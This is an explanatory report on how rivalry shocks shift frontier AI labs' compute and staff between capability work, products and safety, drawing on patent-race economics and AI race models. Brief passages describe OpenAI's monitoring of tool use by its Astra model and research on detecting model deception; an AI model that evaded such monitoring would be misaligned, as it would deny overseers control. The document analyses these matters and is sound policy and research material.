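# How sudden competitive pressure changes what AI labs build and how much safety work they do

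## What a rivalry shock is and what a lab can reallocate

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are the best known. A lab sells access to its current model, builds the next one, and checks whether its models are safe to release. All three jobs use the same chips and many of the same people. When a rival releases something better, or customers start to leave, managers have to decide which job gets fewer chips and people.

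Safety work is an obvious candidate for cuts, because much of it takes time and yields no product. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that competition could lead companies to underinvest in responsible development, in which they include testing and a willingness to delay a release or abandon a project. This is plausible, but a lab under pressure could also drop its side projects, make customers wait, or raise more money instead of cutting anything.

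### What counts as a shock

A rivalry shock is a sudden event, such as a competitor's release or a loss of customers, that makes a lab judge its position worse than it had thought. Competition that a lab expects is not a shock, because the lab's budget already reflects it. If OpenAI's managers expected Google to release a strong model in November and it did, they would learn little from the release and have little reason to change their plans. Outsiders rarely know what managers expected, so they have trouble identifying shocks.

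A lab's competitive position also depends on how well its rivals are doing, so it can suffer a rivalry shock even while its sales grow quickly. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judged that the company had struggled against OpenAI and others.

A shortage of chips or money can lead to the same moves as a rivalry shock. In spring 2026, strong demand for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, caused frequent outages and left the company short of computing power, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Chinese by 凤凰网's *AI价格战升温* (2026). If Anthropic had taken chips from research to serve those customers, an outsider might have read the move as a response to a rival, even though Anthropic was winning.

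Safety incidents also move resources. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, and it extended its monitoring to all use of the model with tools. OpenAI put its monitoring overhead at roughly 20% of the computing power used by the monitored activity. A finding about OpenAI's own model triggered this large reallocation towards safety.

The table below lists the main shocks since late 2022. The release dates of ChatGPT and Gemini 3 come from Goldman (2025), *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, and those of o1 and R1 come from the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), *The AI Race Isn’t Real*. The information on Claude Code's effect on OpenAI comes from a second Wall Street Journal report, relayed by 凤凰网 (2026) in *领先优势丧失、上市蒙阴影，OpenAI如何被Anthropic反超？*, and the information on the newest Google model comes from Mowshowitz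 (2026), *AI #192*.

| Date | Event | Lab under pressure | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 30, 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Google | Goldman |
| September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1, its first "reasoning" model | OpenAI's competitors generally | Arbel and Tokson |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, releases R1 | Meta | Arbel and Tokson |
| November 2025 | Google releases Gemini 3 | OpenAI | Goldman |
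| First half of 2026 | Claude Code wins over business customers; Anthropic's revenue grows faster than OpenAI's | OpenAI | 凤凰网 |
| Summer 2026 | OpenAI releases its GPT-5.6 models and starts a price war | Anthropic | 凤凰网 |
| October 2026 | Google announces Gemini 4 Carbon, which tops a benchmark index | OpenAI and Anthropic, presumably | Mowshowitz |

The last row is the weakest, since it infers pressure from a benchmark alone. The summer 2026 row has better support, but the size of the shift depends on the data source. OpenRouter, a startup that gives developers access to many companies' models, found that Anthropic's share of about 120,000 businesses' combined spending on Anthropic and OpenAI fell from three quarters at the start of the year to about half in September. Ramp, a corporate card company with data on more than 70,000 American firms, found that Anthropic passed OpenAI in May,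 by 41% to 39%, and still led in July, by nearly 44% to nearly 40%, although OpenAI was growing faster in the third quarter (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*).

OpenRouter's customers are mostly AI startups, which probably switch models more readily than other firms. The evidence on expectations is better, and expectations matter more for the definition. In *OpenAI narrows gap as Anthropic's Fable 5 loses enterprise momentum*, Chang (2026) reported that Anthropic's flagship model had won less business than expected.

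### Whether there is a race at all

The lab under pressure keeps changing, which fits Arbel and Tokson's objection to calling AI competition a race. They argue that AI competition, unlike a race, has no finish line. They write mainly about the United States and China, but much of their argument also applies to companies. Knowledge leaks between labs. For example, OpenAI kept quiet about how o1 worked, but DeepSeek had mastered the same approach four months later. AI products also show few of the network effects that let an early entrant hold on to a market.

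The strongest argument that a lead could last is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system good enough to improve itself would compound its owner's advantage. Arbel and Tokson doubt that the gains would compound for long, because returns usually diminish and chips and electricity would run short. Anthropic appears to disagree. In Mowshowitz's reading of its stock-market prospectus, self-improvement is the core of the business plan, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it.

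A rivalry shock can happen in a race with no end point, as long as a lab has a position it can lose. Askell and colleagues describe a perpetual race, in which companies try to stay ahead of each other indefinitely and still have reason to hurry, especially when the gap between them is small. In such a race, the leader (the company that is ahead) and the laggard (the one behind) can change places any number of times.

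The objection does apply to the size of the effect. If a lead lasts four months and latecomers do well, a lab loses little by coming second, and a sensible one would give up little safety to avoid that. Askell and colleagues concede this for markets where being first brings little advantage. But managers act on what they believe about the prize, so a lab will still race if its managers believe that the first to reach some point wins.

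### What a lab can move

Reallocation means moving staff, computing power, management attention or calendar time from one activity to another inside a lab. Six activities compete for them:

- capability research, the experiments and training runs that make the next model stronger
- consumer products, such as the ChatGPT app
- agent products, which sell agentic capability: a model's ability to carry out tasks of many steps with tools, such as writing and running code, with little human direction
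- safety research, meant to make models behave as intended and to detect when they do not
- pre-release evaluation, the tests of a model's dangerous abilities and behaviour before release
- serving customers, which means running finished models to answer their requests (engineers call this inference)

The line between safety research and capability research is blurry. Training a model to follow instructions more exactly, for example, is safety research and also improves the product. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), which calls for labs to log and publish how they use their chips, devotes a whole supplement to distinguishing capability research from other research. A lab that wants to look careful has some freedom in where it draws that line.

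Computing power, or compute, is the easiest of the four resources to count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. In 2025 OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between serving users and research, including training. Even at this scale, labs run short and often complain of being "compute constrained", which Fortune (2026) explained as being unable to do open-ended research, train new models and serve existing customers all at once. Fortune (2026) also reported from an industry conference that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has called allocating chips "pain and suffering".

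Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab as dividing a committed stock of compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Extra compute for safety must come from one of the other two. Taking it from capability research delays new capabilities, while taking it from customers does not. Likewise, until new chips arrive, a lab can add compute to a threatened product only by taking it from another use.

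Labs may be able to reallocate more of their research budgets than the talk of giant training runs suggests. Final training runs took only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI. The rest went to experiments, including safety experiments, and other development work. Managers can postpone this work piece by piece without affecting the flagship model.

Staff are harder to divide than chips, because an engineer who knows how to train agents can't spend the same week on an agent product and on safety tests. Management attention leaves the least trace in public records. It is most visible when a company internally declares a code red, meaning that one problem takes priority over other work, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did in December 2025.

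Calendar time, unlike a lab's other resources, can't be moved from testing to another team. If a lab cuts a week of testing, the release comes sooner, and the cut has a visible effect only if the testers would have found a problem in that week. How much time a lab allows depends on its deployment caution, meaning its willingness to delay, restrict or cancel a release because of risk. Some labs write down part of this caution in a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards.

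### Why some moves take days and others months

A lab can shift attention in a day with one memo, and it can move a release date overnight, at least on paper. It can pause an activity even faster. Under OpenAI's monitoring rules of August 2026, staff who cannot show within 30 minutes that an alarm is false are expected to pause the activity.

A lab can also reallocate the chips it already controls. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that in 2023 and 2024, OpenAI's managers reassessed the compute budget every quarter, and researchers could request "flex" compute in between. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent years building a system that assigns work to four makes of chip across several cloud companies. A lab without such a system would find it harder to switch its chips between jobs.

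New capacity is slow to arrive. Forlini reports that Anthropic has committed $417 billion to deals that start in 2026 or 2027, and a further $125 billion to $150 billion to capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. Staff can be redirected faster than new capacity can be added, but more slowly than existing capacity can be redirected. A manager can reassign a team in an afternoon, but the team may need months to become useful in an unfamiliar area, and hiring takes longer.

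So a lab must at first respond to a shock mostly with the resources it already has. If safety work loses chips or people to a threatened product, the loss should be easiest to see in the first weeks and months, before new money and chips can hide it.

### More effort, different effort, or a smaller share

Arguments about competition and safety often conflate three questions: whether a lab's total effort rises, whether its direction changes (say, from consumer products towards agents), and whether safety work shrinks as a share of the total or in absolute terms. The answers can differ. Suppose a lab's compute triples in a year, about the rate at which OpenAI's compute spending has grown. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) gives a higher rate for Anthropic.

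| Activity | Units before | Share before | Units after | Share after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability research | 500 | 50% | 1,620 | 54% |
| Serving customers | 400 | 40% | 1,200 | 40% |
| Safety research and evaluation | 100 | 10% | 180 | 6% |
| Total | 1,000 | 100% | 3,000 | 100% |

Suppose a lab triples its total compute and raises safety compute from 100 units to 180. The lab can truthfully announce that safety compute rose by 80%, although safety's share of the total fell by two fifths. A critic could point out that safety would have had 300 units at the old share.

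Whether the amount of safety spending or its share of total spending matters more depends on the work. The cost of monitoring grows with the activity it covers, so if usage triples while the monitoring budget rises by 80%, more of the usage goes unmonitored unless monitoring gets cheaper. If a research problem takes a fixed amount of work, 180 units of spending solve more of it than 100, regardless of what the capability teams spend. But if stronger models keep creating new problems, the share matters again.

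Promises can blur the distinction. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged to the control of future superhuman AI 20% of the compute it had "secured to date", over four years. One of Kahn's sources said that there were never clear metrics for calculating the figure. It sounds like a share, yet a fifth of a stock fixed in 2023 is an amount. Epoch AI's estimates allow a rough calculation. If the stock was the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2023, about 103,000 top-end chips of that time, a fifth of it is some 21,000 chips, or a little over 1% of OpenAI's capacity two years later. (The true figure could be higher, since "secured" may have covered chips on order.)

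### What would show that a shock caused a change

Good evidence of a causal effect would need a shock with a known date, a record from before it, and a comparison with what would have happened anyway.

Specifying the date of a rivalry shock makes it harder for an analyst to blame whichever release happened to precede a decision. Rivals release models so often that almost any decision inside a lab follows some release by a few weeks.

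Records from before a shock are scarce because labs have rarely published how they divide their resources. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post from September 2026, proposes tracking how labs allocate compute and gives a first snapshot. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reported that safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's research and development compute between July 13 and 20. This is the company's own estimate for a single week, which may already fall inside that summer's price war. Monthly estimates would provide the kind of record that a causal claim needs. The denominator also matters, because 6% of research compute is 3% of total compute for a lab that spends half its compute on serving customers.

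The hardest part of measuring a rivalry shock's effect is estimating what the lab would have done without it. Goldman reported that when Google released Gemini 3, OpenAI was also facing what Altman called "temporary economic headwinds", was counting on raising another $100 billion, and had lost dozens of researchers to competitors. Any change OpenAI made that winter therefore has at least four possible explanations. Another lab could serve as a comparison if the shock hadn't affected it, but a strong release by Google affects all of Google's rivals at once. The lab's own earlier trend is usually the best substitute, but nobody outside the lab has a long enough record to establish it.

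A rival's release also shows other labs what works. According to Arbel and Tokson, o1 showed that reasoning models would work at scale, and competitors then moved effort towards a goal they knew was achievable. The competitors might have done the same after reading the result in a journal, with no customers at stake, so a change in what a lab builds is weak evidence of pressure. Shorter testing is stronger evidence, because learning that a method works gives a lab no reason to test its own model less.

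## R&D race models: which projects competition favours

Economists have built models of research races since the 1970s, mostly with patents in mind. In these models, several firms spend money on the same invention, and the first to finish wins the prize. The early models are about how hard firms work. Later ones let firms choose what to work on, which is closer to the decision a lab faces after a rivalry shock.

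### How hard firms work

*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models a race in which identical firms each invest once, at the start. A bigger investment gives a firm a better chance of finishing in any given week, but the exact date is random. Loury found that each firm invests less when it has more rivals, because it is less likely to win. The invention still arrives sooner, since more firms are trying. Some of the investment is wasted, because each firm ignores how its spending lowers the others' chances and because too many firms enter.

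The result that rivals reduce each firm's effort depends on how firms pay for research. Vickers's doctoral thesis, *Patent Races and Market Structure* (1985), compares Loury's model with a 1980 variant by Lee and Wilde, in which firms pay as they go and stop when somebody wins. In that variant, each firm works harder when it has more rivals, although it may spend less in total because the race ends sooner. An AI lab commits to chips years ahead, as in Loury's model, but pays its researchers by the month, as in Lee and Wilde's, so these models don't show whether more competition raises or lowers its effort.

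These models also have no leaders or laggards, because a firm's chance of success next week depends only on its current effort, not on what it has already learned. Vickers remarked that they are not, properly speaking, models of races.

### Leaders, laggards and giving up

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) describes two players who take turns to move towards a finishing line, pay for every step, and can see each other's position. If one player is far enough ahead, the other gives up at once, and the leader carries on as if it had no rival. The lead needed depends on how far each player is from the line, how much each values the prize, how patient each is and how efficiently each turns money into progress. A player that is further from the line can still make its rival give up, if the rival knows that the player values the prize much more. Competition changes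 the winner's behaviour only when the two are closely matched, and then only at the start, when the player with the first move jumps far enough ahead to make the other give up.

Laggards give up this completely only because the model leaves out luck. In his thesis, Vickers also solved a three-stage race in which luck decides when each stage ends, so a laggard always has some chance of winning. The table gives a firm's rate of effort, with the value of the prize set to 1.

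| Stages the firm has left | Rival has 1 left | Rival has 2 left | Rival has 3 left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.378 | 0.170 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.359 | 0.308 |
| 3 | 0.069 | 0.190 | 0.299 |

A rival's advance is a move of one column to the left. If two firms have two stages left each and one finishes a stage, the other cuts its effort from 0.359 to 0.250. If a firm has one stage left and its rival catches up from two, the firm raises its effort from 0.378 to 0.667. A firm that was already behind, with three stages left to its rival's two, cuts its effort by almost two thirds when the rival advances again. So a rival's advance makes a threatened leader work harder and a laggard slacken. OpenAI looked like a threatened leader when Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, though nobody knows how many stages either company had left, or whether the idea of a last stage makes sense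 for AI at all.

These numbers come from one convenient cost function, and Vickers did not claim that they were general. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found the same broad pattern in their main model, where the leader makes more effort than the follower and efforts rise as the gap narrows. *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment* tested the 1987 model in the laboratory and found less support for the theory. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were only a little behind, and the race did not turn into a near-monopoly as the gap widened.

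### Why competition can raise or lower effort

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) extended the reasoning about leaders and laggards to whole industries. In its model, a firm's incentive to innovate depends on the difference between its profit before it innovates and its profit afterwards. When two firms are neck and neck, fiercer competition reduces the profit of a firm that stands still more than that of one that pulls ahead, so both have more reason to innovate. A laggard earns little in any case, so fiercer competition mainly reduces what it would earn by catching up, which gives it less reason to try.

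As competition increases, innovation first rises and then falls, so a graph of the two looks like an upside-down U. This happens because the mix of industries changes. When competition is weak, more industries have evenly matched firms, and some extra competition raises innovation on average. Once competition is strong, more industries have a clear leader and laggards, and extra competition lowers innovation.

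Aghion and colleagues found this shape in data on 311 London-listed firms in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often other patents cited them, and competition by how thin profit margins were. Innovation peaked where margins averaged about 5% of sales, near the middle of the sample. Successful innovators can also weaken competition, so to isolate competition's effect they used policy changes that altered it for unrelated reasons, such as the Thatcher government's privatisations and the European single market, and found the same shape. The shape was similar when they measured research spending instead of patents, but that sample was much smaller and the result was not statistically significant.

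The data describe gradual changes in whole industries, so the curve is a poor guide to what one lab does in the weeks after a rival's release. The reasoning behind the curve applies better. The lead among frontier labs has changed several times since 2022, so they look more like neck-and-neck firms than like a leader and rivals too far behind to catch up. If so, a shock should usually raise their total effort, but which projects get the extra effort is a separate question.

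### A slow project and a quick one

Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2022), in *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation*, let firms choose between a slow, valuable project and a quick, less valuable one. They illustrate this with an epidemic, where the slow project is a vaccine and the quick one is a treatment drug. The vaccine is worth 10 if it comes first, but only 5 if the drug already exists, because fewer people then need it. The drug is worth 6 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second. Developing the vaccine first and the drug second gives a total value of 13, while the opposite order gives 11.

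The model has N firms, each with one unit of research effort. When a firm finishes a project, it receives the full value of its invention to society. Every firm then turns to the remaining project, and each is equally likely to win that one too. Bryan and colleagues assumed that winners receive the full value so that any distortion in the model comes from racing and not from inventors being underpaid.

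Some notation is needed to state the result:

- λ_A and λ_B are the speeds of the projects, meaning the rate at which one firm working full-time finishes them.
- π_1A and π_1B are the payoffs for finishing A or B first, here 10 and 6.
- P_A is the total value of finishing A first: its own payoff plus the discounted value of B, which follows. P_B is the same for B.
- r is the discount rate.

Suppose that putting everyone on A is the efficient choice. Then all firms working on A is an equilibrium, meaning that no firm gains by switching alone, if and only if

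λ_A P_A ≥ λ_B P_B − λ_A P_A × N(λ_B − λ_A)/(r + Nλ_A) + (N − 1)(λ_B π_1B − λ_A π_1A)

Without its last term, this is the condition under which a planner who cared only about total value would start everyone on A. It compares the projects' expected value per unit of time, with a correction because a quick project is soon finished and its flow of value then stops.

The last term is the racing term. Bryan and colleagues give no speeds for their illustration, so this example assumes that a lone firm needs a year on average for A and half a year for B (λ_A = 1, λ_B = 2), and that r = 0.5. A firm trying to be first can then expect 2 × 6 = 12 a year from B and 1 × 10 = 10 from A, so switching to B gains it 2 a year in immediate winnings. Switching also makes the worse order of inventions more likely, but the firm bears only part of that loss because it has just one chance in N of winning whatever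 is left after the first invention. The more firms there are, the less of the loss it bears, which is why the term grows with N − 1.

With two firms, the condition holds because the left side is 12.67 and the right side is 11.87 (9.87 plus a racing term of 2). With three firms, the racing term doubles to 4 and the condition fails, because the left side is 12.77 and the right side is 13.63 (9.63 plus 4). A planner would still choose A by a wide margin (12.77 against 9.63). The payoffs to a single firm show the same result more directly.

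| Expected payoff to one firm | Two firms | Three firms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone works on A | 5.07 | 3.65 |
| It switches to B while the others stay on A | 4.95 | 3.71 |
| Everyone works on B | 4.44 | 3.16 |

With three firms, each does better by choosing B whatever the other two do. All three therefore choose B and get 3.16 each, instead of the 3.65 they would get if all chose A, and the total value is 13% lower. With two firms, both choosing A is stable, but so is both choosing B, and they could get stuck there. In the three-firm case, a firm that switches to B while the others stay on A gains little (3.71 against 3.65), so slightly different speeds could turn the gain into a loss. But Bryan and colleagues proved that with enough firms the efficient arrangement is never stable.

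In Bryan and colleagues' model, the number of competitors causes the distortion. If every payoff doubles and the number of firms stays the same, no firm changes project. Higher payoffs matter only because they attract new firms. Bryan and colleagues therefore warned that general research subsidies make the distortion worse, and preferred joint ventures or subsidies for the slow project alone.

The model fits some rivalry shocks better than others. DeepSeek's arrival among the leading labs in January 2025 was close to the entry of a new firm, but a new release from an established competitor is not. Taken literally, the model also implies that once a rival succeeds with the quick project, everyone else will switch to the slow one, because B can no longer be won. That makes sense for a patented drug, but AI labs can copy each other's methods within months, so a lab that comes second with an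 agent product can still sell one.

### What the Covid-19 data add

Bryan and colleagues tried to measure the distortion in the rush to treat Covid-19. They used a commercial database of drug projects, with data up to June 2020, soon after governments began to subsidise vaccines heavily. Vaccines made up 46% of the projects before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic on March 11, 2020, and 19% afterwards. Many of the late entrants had little experience, but the vaccine share also fell, from 76% to 51%, among firms that had previously worked on both a vaccine and a drug for an infectious disease.

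This pattern fits racing, but it would also appear if the firms with the most promising vaccine technology had started first. The researchers then fitted a model in which firms enter one at a time and commit to a single project. They inferred from the number of firms choosing vaccines despite the competition that a vaccine was worth about 41 times as much as another drug, with a wide margin of error. They calculated that a planner with the same stream of firms would have put about 140 of the 347 projects into vaccines, 74% more than the 81 in the model of the actual market. In a separate exercise, the planner put 17% more firms on new compounds instead of existing drugs.

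Racing explains only a small part of the vaccine gap. Bryan and colleagues assumed, from a rough earlier estimate, that a medical invention is worth 2.7 times as much to society as it earns its inventor. If inventors had received that full value, about 134 firms would have chosen vaccines. The remaining shortfall of six firms, or 10.2% of the gap, is due to racing. For new compounds, racing accounts for 34% of a smaller gap.

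The 74% depends heavily on the assumed 2.7. When the researchers set the social value equal to the private value, the planner moved less than one firm. The share due to racing varies less, from about 8% to 15% across the variants of the vaccine model they tried. Including racing also improves the model's fit, since a version in which firms ignored their rivals had 2.6 times the mean squared error.

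Bryan and colleagues' most useful result for rivalry shocks comes from simulations that changed only what firms expected, keeping the actual number of firms fixed and giving inventors the full social value of their inventions. If the early entrants had foreseen the later rush, 108 firms would have worked on vaccines instead of 134. If the late entrants had expected the slower early pace to continue, 166 would have. Each change in belief moved several times as many firms as the six in the racing gap. But nobody asked the firms what they actually believed, and Bryan and colleagues urge caution because their assumptions, such as every inventor being motivated by profit, are false as stated.

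### Crowding and the cost of switching

In *On the Direction of Innovation*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) found that competition puts too many researchers on "hot" problems, those with the highest return. This seems at first to conflict with Bryan and colleagues' model, in which competition favours the less valuable project.

The disagreement is mostly about words. Hopenhayn and Squintani measure a problem's return as its value times the speed of discovery, minus the cost of working on it, so an easy problem of modest value can be hot. In the example above, B brings in 12 a year and A brings in 10, so B is the hot project. If the more valuable project also had the higher return, they would expect too many researchers to work on that one instead.

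The mechanism is different, though. Suppose there are two researchers and two problems, one worth 3 and the other worth 1. A single researcher has a 3/8 chance of solving either problem, and two working on the same problem have a 1/2 chance. If one researcher is already working on the more valuable problem, a second raises the chance of solving it by 1/8, which adds 3/8 in expected value. The second researcher would add the same amount by working on the other problem, but can expect a larger reward from joining the first: half of the expected prize, or 3/4. Half of that reward is new value, and the other half is a loss to the first researcher.

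Hopenhayn and Squintani estimated that the best allocation of researchers could be worth up to about 20% more than the market's, in a rough calculation that assumes researchers can't switch problems once they have chosen one. They think the losses can be much larger when researchers do switch, because each time someone solves a problem, everyone else working on it has to pay to start on another. A researcher who joins a crowded field ignores the cost that an early success would impose on the rest. If switching were free and researchers never got in each other's way, the market in their model would be efficient.

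In the model, researchers never abandon an unsolved problem. They move when someone solves it, so a rival's success triggers reallocation. AI labs also move people off unsolved problems. But switching does set them back, as it does in the model, because reassigned staff are slow to become useful, and moving them back sets the lab back again. A lab therefore has reason to ignore small shocks, and a move made in a hurry may last longer than the emergency.

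### What A and B might be in an AI lab

None of these economists was writing about AI labs, so matching their projects to a lab's activities is a matter of interpretation. B most naturally corresponds to new features for an agent product or a modest update to an existing model. A could be a new training method that takes two years to work out, or slow safety research, such as learning to detect deception from a model's internal workings.

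The model fits AI labs fairly well when A is slow capability research. Both projects earn money, and releasing a decent agent product today reduces what a better one can earn later, just as the drug reduces what the vaccine can earn. In that case, more competitors should lead to more quick products and less slow research.

These models fit safety research less well. A lab that solves a safety problem gets only part of the benefit, since its rivals and the public gain too. The same shortfall accounts for nine tenths of the vaccine gap. A lab with no rivals would also face it, so a small safety budget is not in itself evidence of racing.

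Safety research and agent products may not be substitutes either. A drug makes a vaccine less valuable, but agents that can act on their own probably make safety research more valuable. If A were worth 12 after B instead of 5, doing B first would yield a total of 18, against 13 for the opposite order, so it would be right to start with the quick project. These totals leave out any harm done before A arrives, which models with a risk of catastrophe are designed to include.

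Pre-release evaluation is a step inside a project, so it is neither A nor B. Firms in these models either finish a project or don't, and they can't skip steps. A structural biologist in a race, by contrast, can finish sooner by doing worse work.

The strongest objection to equating safety with A is that some safety work is quick and makes the product sell better. Companies won't hand their files to an agent that ignores instructions or deletes things, so a lab that fixes such faults can win customers within weeks. This work resembles B in speed and payoff, so competition should favour it. If the models apply at all, labs would respond to a rivalry shock by putting more safety researchers on faults that customers notice and fewer on slow problems whose solution would benefit everyone. A lab's total spending on safety could still stay level or even rise.

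## AI race models: how competition divides resources between speed and safety

In most models of AI races, unlike in patent-race models, a lab gains speed by giving up some safety, and a disaster at one lab hurts all the others.

Nearly all of these models compare fixed situations, such as a race between two labs and a race between three. They describe how labs behave once everyone has adjusted, not what happens in the weeks after a rival's release. An analyst can apply them to a sudden rise in competition only by treating it as a change in one input, usually a smaller lead, one more lab or a larger prize.

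### A smaller lead

Most later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Each team in the model has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

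A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e, which Armstrong and his co-authors call enmity, measures how much teams mind a rival winning. At e = 0 they don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team wins, and its safety level is

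s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1,

where Δ is its lead in capability over the second team. To see why, suppose the leader chooses safety s. The second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. Overtaking is the better choice whenever es is greater than Δ, so a leader that wants to keep its place can't choose a safety level above Δ/e.

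Suppose that e = 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.3. The leader can choose a safety level of 0.6, because the second team's expected payoff is then 0.3 whether it overtakes or not. If the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the leader stays at 0.6, the second team can overtake with a safety level just under 0.5, which raises its expected payoff from 0.3 to just under 0.5. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.2, and the probability of disaster rises from 40% to 80%.

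In this model, the size of the lead matters, not who holds it. If a laggard jumps ahead and opens a lead of 0.3, the winner's safety level is still 0.6. If the leader pulls further away, the race becomes safer. The effect of Google's Gemini 3 release on safety would therefore have depended on whether it narrowed or widened the gap between the top two labs. A larger prize reduces safety by raising e, which measures how bad a rival's victory would be. If e doubles from 0.5 to 1, a lead of 0.3 supports a safety level of only 0.3.

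A release also shows competitors how capable a lab is. Armstrong and colleagues found that the race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Their formulas give the following probabilities of disaster when e = 0.5 and capabilities range from 0 to 0.4, a range narrow enough that cutting safety can easily outweigh a difference in skill.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
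| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 60% | 84% |
| Everyone's capability | 73% | 87% |
| Only its own capability | 82% | 89% |

The order of the last two rows can reverse when skill matters more. These results are averages over all the gaps that chance might produce, and a release that reveals a wide gap still makes the race safer than one that reveals a narrow gap.

These results are all theorems, but they depend on a very simple race in which each unit of safety reduces capability by one unit, the winner takes everything, and the losers' precautions don't matter. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach the same point by cutting safety a little at a time in response to each other, but they didn't model that process or say how long it would take.

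### One more lab

More teams make the race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model, except in some cases where each team knows only its own capability. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result with a different model, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of being first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Safety lowers the risk that AGI ends in catastrophe. Spreading the same total resources over more firms leads the industry to put more of them into speed, which raises the risk.

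A firm can expect to gain from reaching AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the expected value is negative, but firms race anyway. Dziuda explained in an article from her university, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of catastrophe also depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. Extra resources lower the risk when there are few firms, because, as Dziuda put it, firms then have room to pursue both safety and capability, but raise it when there are many. So if a lab responds to a rival's release by raising another $100 billion, safety could improve or worsen, and nobody has measured which side of the critical number today's industry is on.

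The result about the number of firms fits researchers who leave one lab to found another and take investors with them, because total resources stay about the same. It fits DeepSeek less well, because DeepSeek brought its own staff and chips, so its arrival increased both the number of firms and the industry's total resources.

Polborn (2025) had earlier reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. In the model, every player has its own version of a risky technology and decides how tightly to restrict it. The least restricted version determines the risk for everyone. Looser restrictions make a player's version more powerful and so improve its chance of winning. In any equilibrium where players don't randomise, they all choose the same restrictions, and the player that values winning most determines how loose these can be.

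Recklessness in this model is worst with two players and falls as more join, because a small loosening is less likely to change who wins. This needs one condition. If π is the value of winning to the most reckless player, with the loss from catastrophe set to 1, then the pull towards looser restrictions is proportional to

(N − 1)π / (N(N + π))

for N players. With π = 0.1, the pull is about a third weaker with five players than with two. With π above 1, a third player makes it stronger. The pull also grows with how decisive a technical advantage is, and if an advantage is decisive enough, players drop all restrictions even when they value winning very little.

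The effect of an extra lab therefore depends on whether labs compete for a fixed pool of resources and on how much they fear catastrophe compared with losing. In Polborn's model, a newcomer that cares more about winning than any existing lab can loosen everyone's restrictions, but a more cautious newcomer can't tighten them by its own example.

### A larger prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to estimate how much competition speeds up labs. His model covers a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses a fixed share of its compute to devote to capability research. Safety research always gets 5%, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future value of all three. Arriving early improves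 a lab's chance of winning a prize for commercial leadership.

Slower research usually lowers the danger in the model, because safety researchers have more time to learn before each new level of capability. V, the value of a month, is the amount of danger that one more month removes. A lab slows down as long as V is above a certain hurdle. If one rule sets the research share for all labs, the hurdle is

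V = r,

where r is the monthly discount rate. If the labs race, it is

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, κ measures how much an earlier arrival improves a lab's odds, and π is here the prize's share of the industry's total value.

Two things raise the hurdle. A lab counts only 1/N of the danger its speed adds, because the rest falls on its rivals, so r becomes Nr. A lab that arrives earlier also takes some of its rivals' chance of the prize, which adds the second term. That term disappears under a common rule because no lab gets ahead. With Gan's numbers, the hurdle is 0.25% a month under a common rule and 8.3% a month in a race.

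Racing labs provably go faster than a common rule would let them, as long as V rises with the research share. But the sizes of the effects depend on inputs that Gan chose to fit an illustrative scenario.

| Situation | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, and speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
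| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
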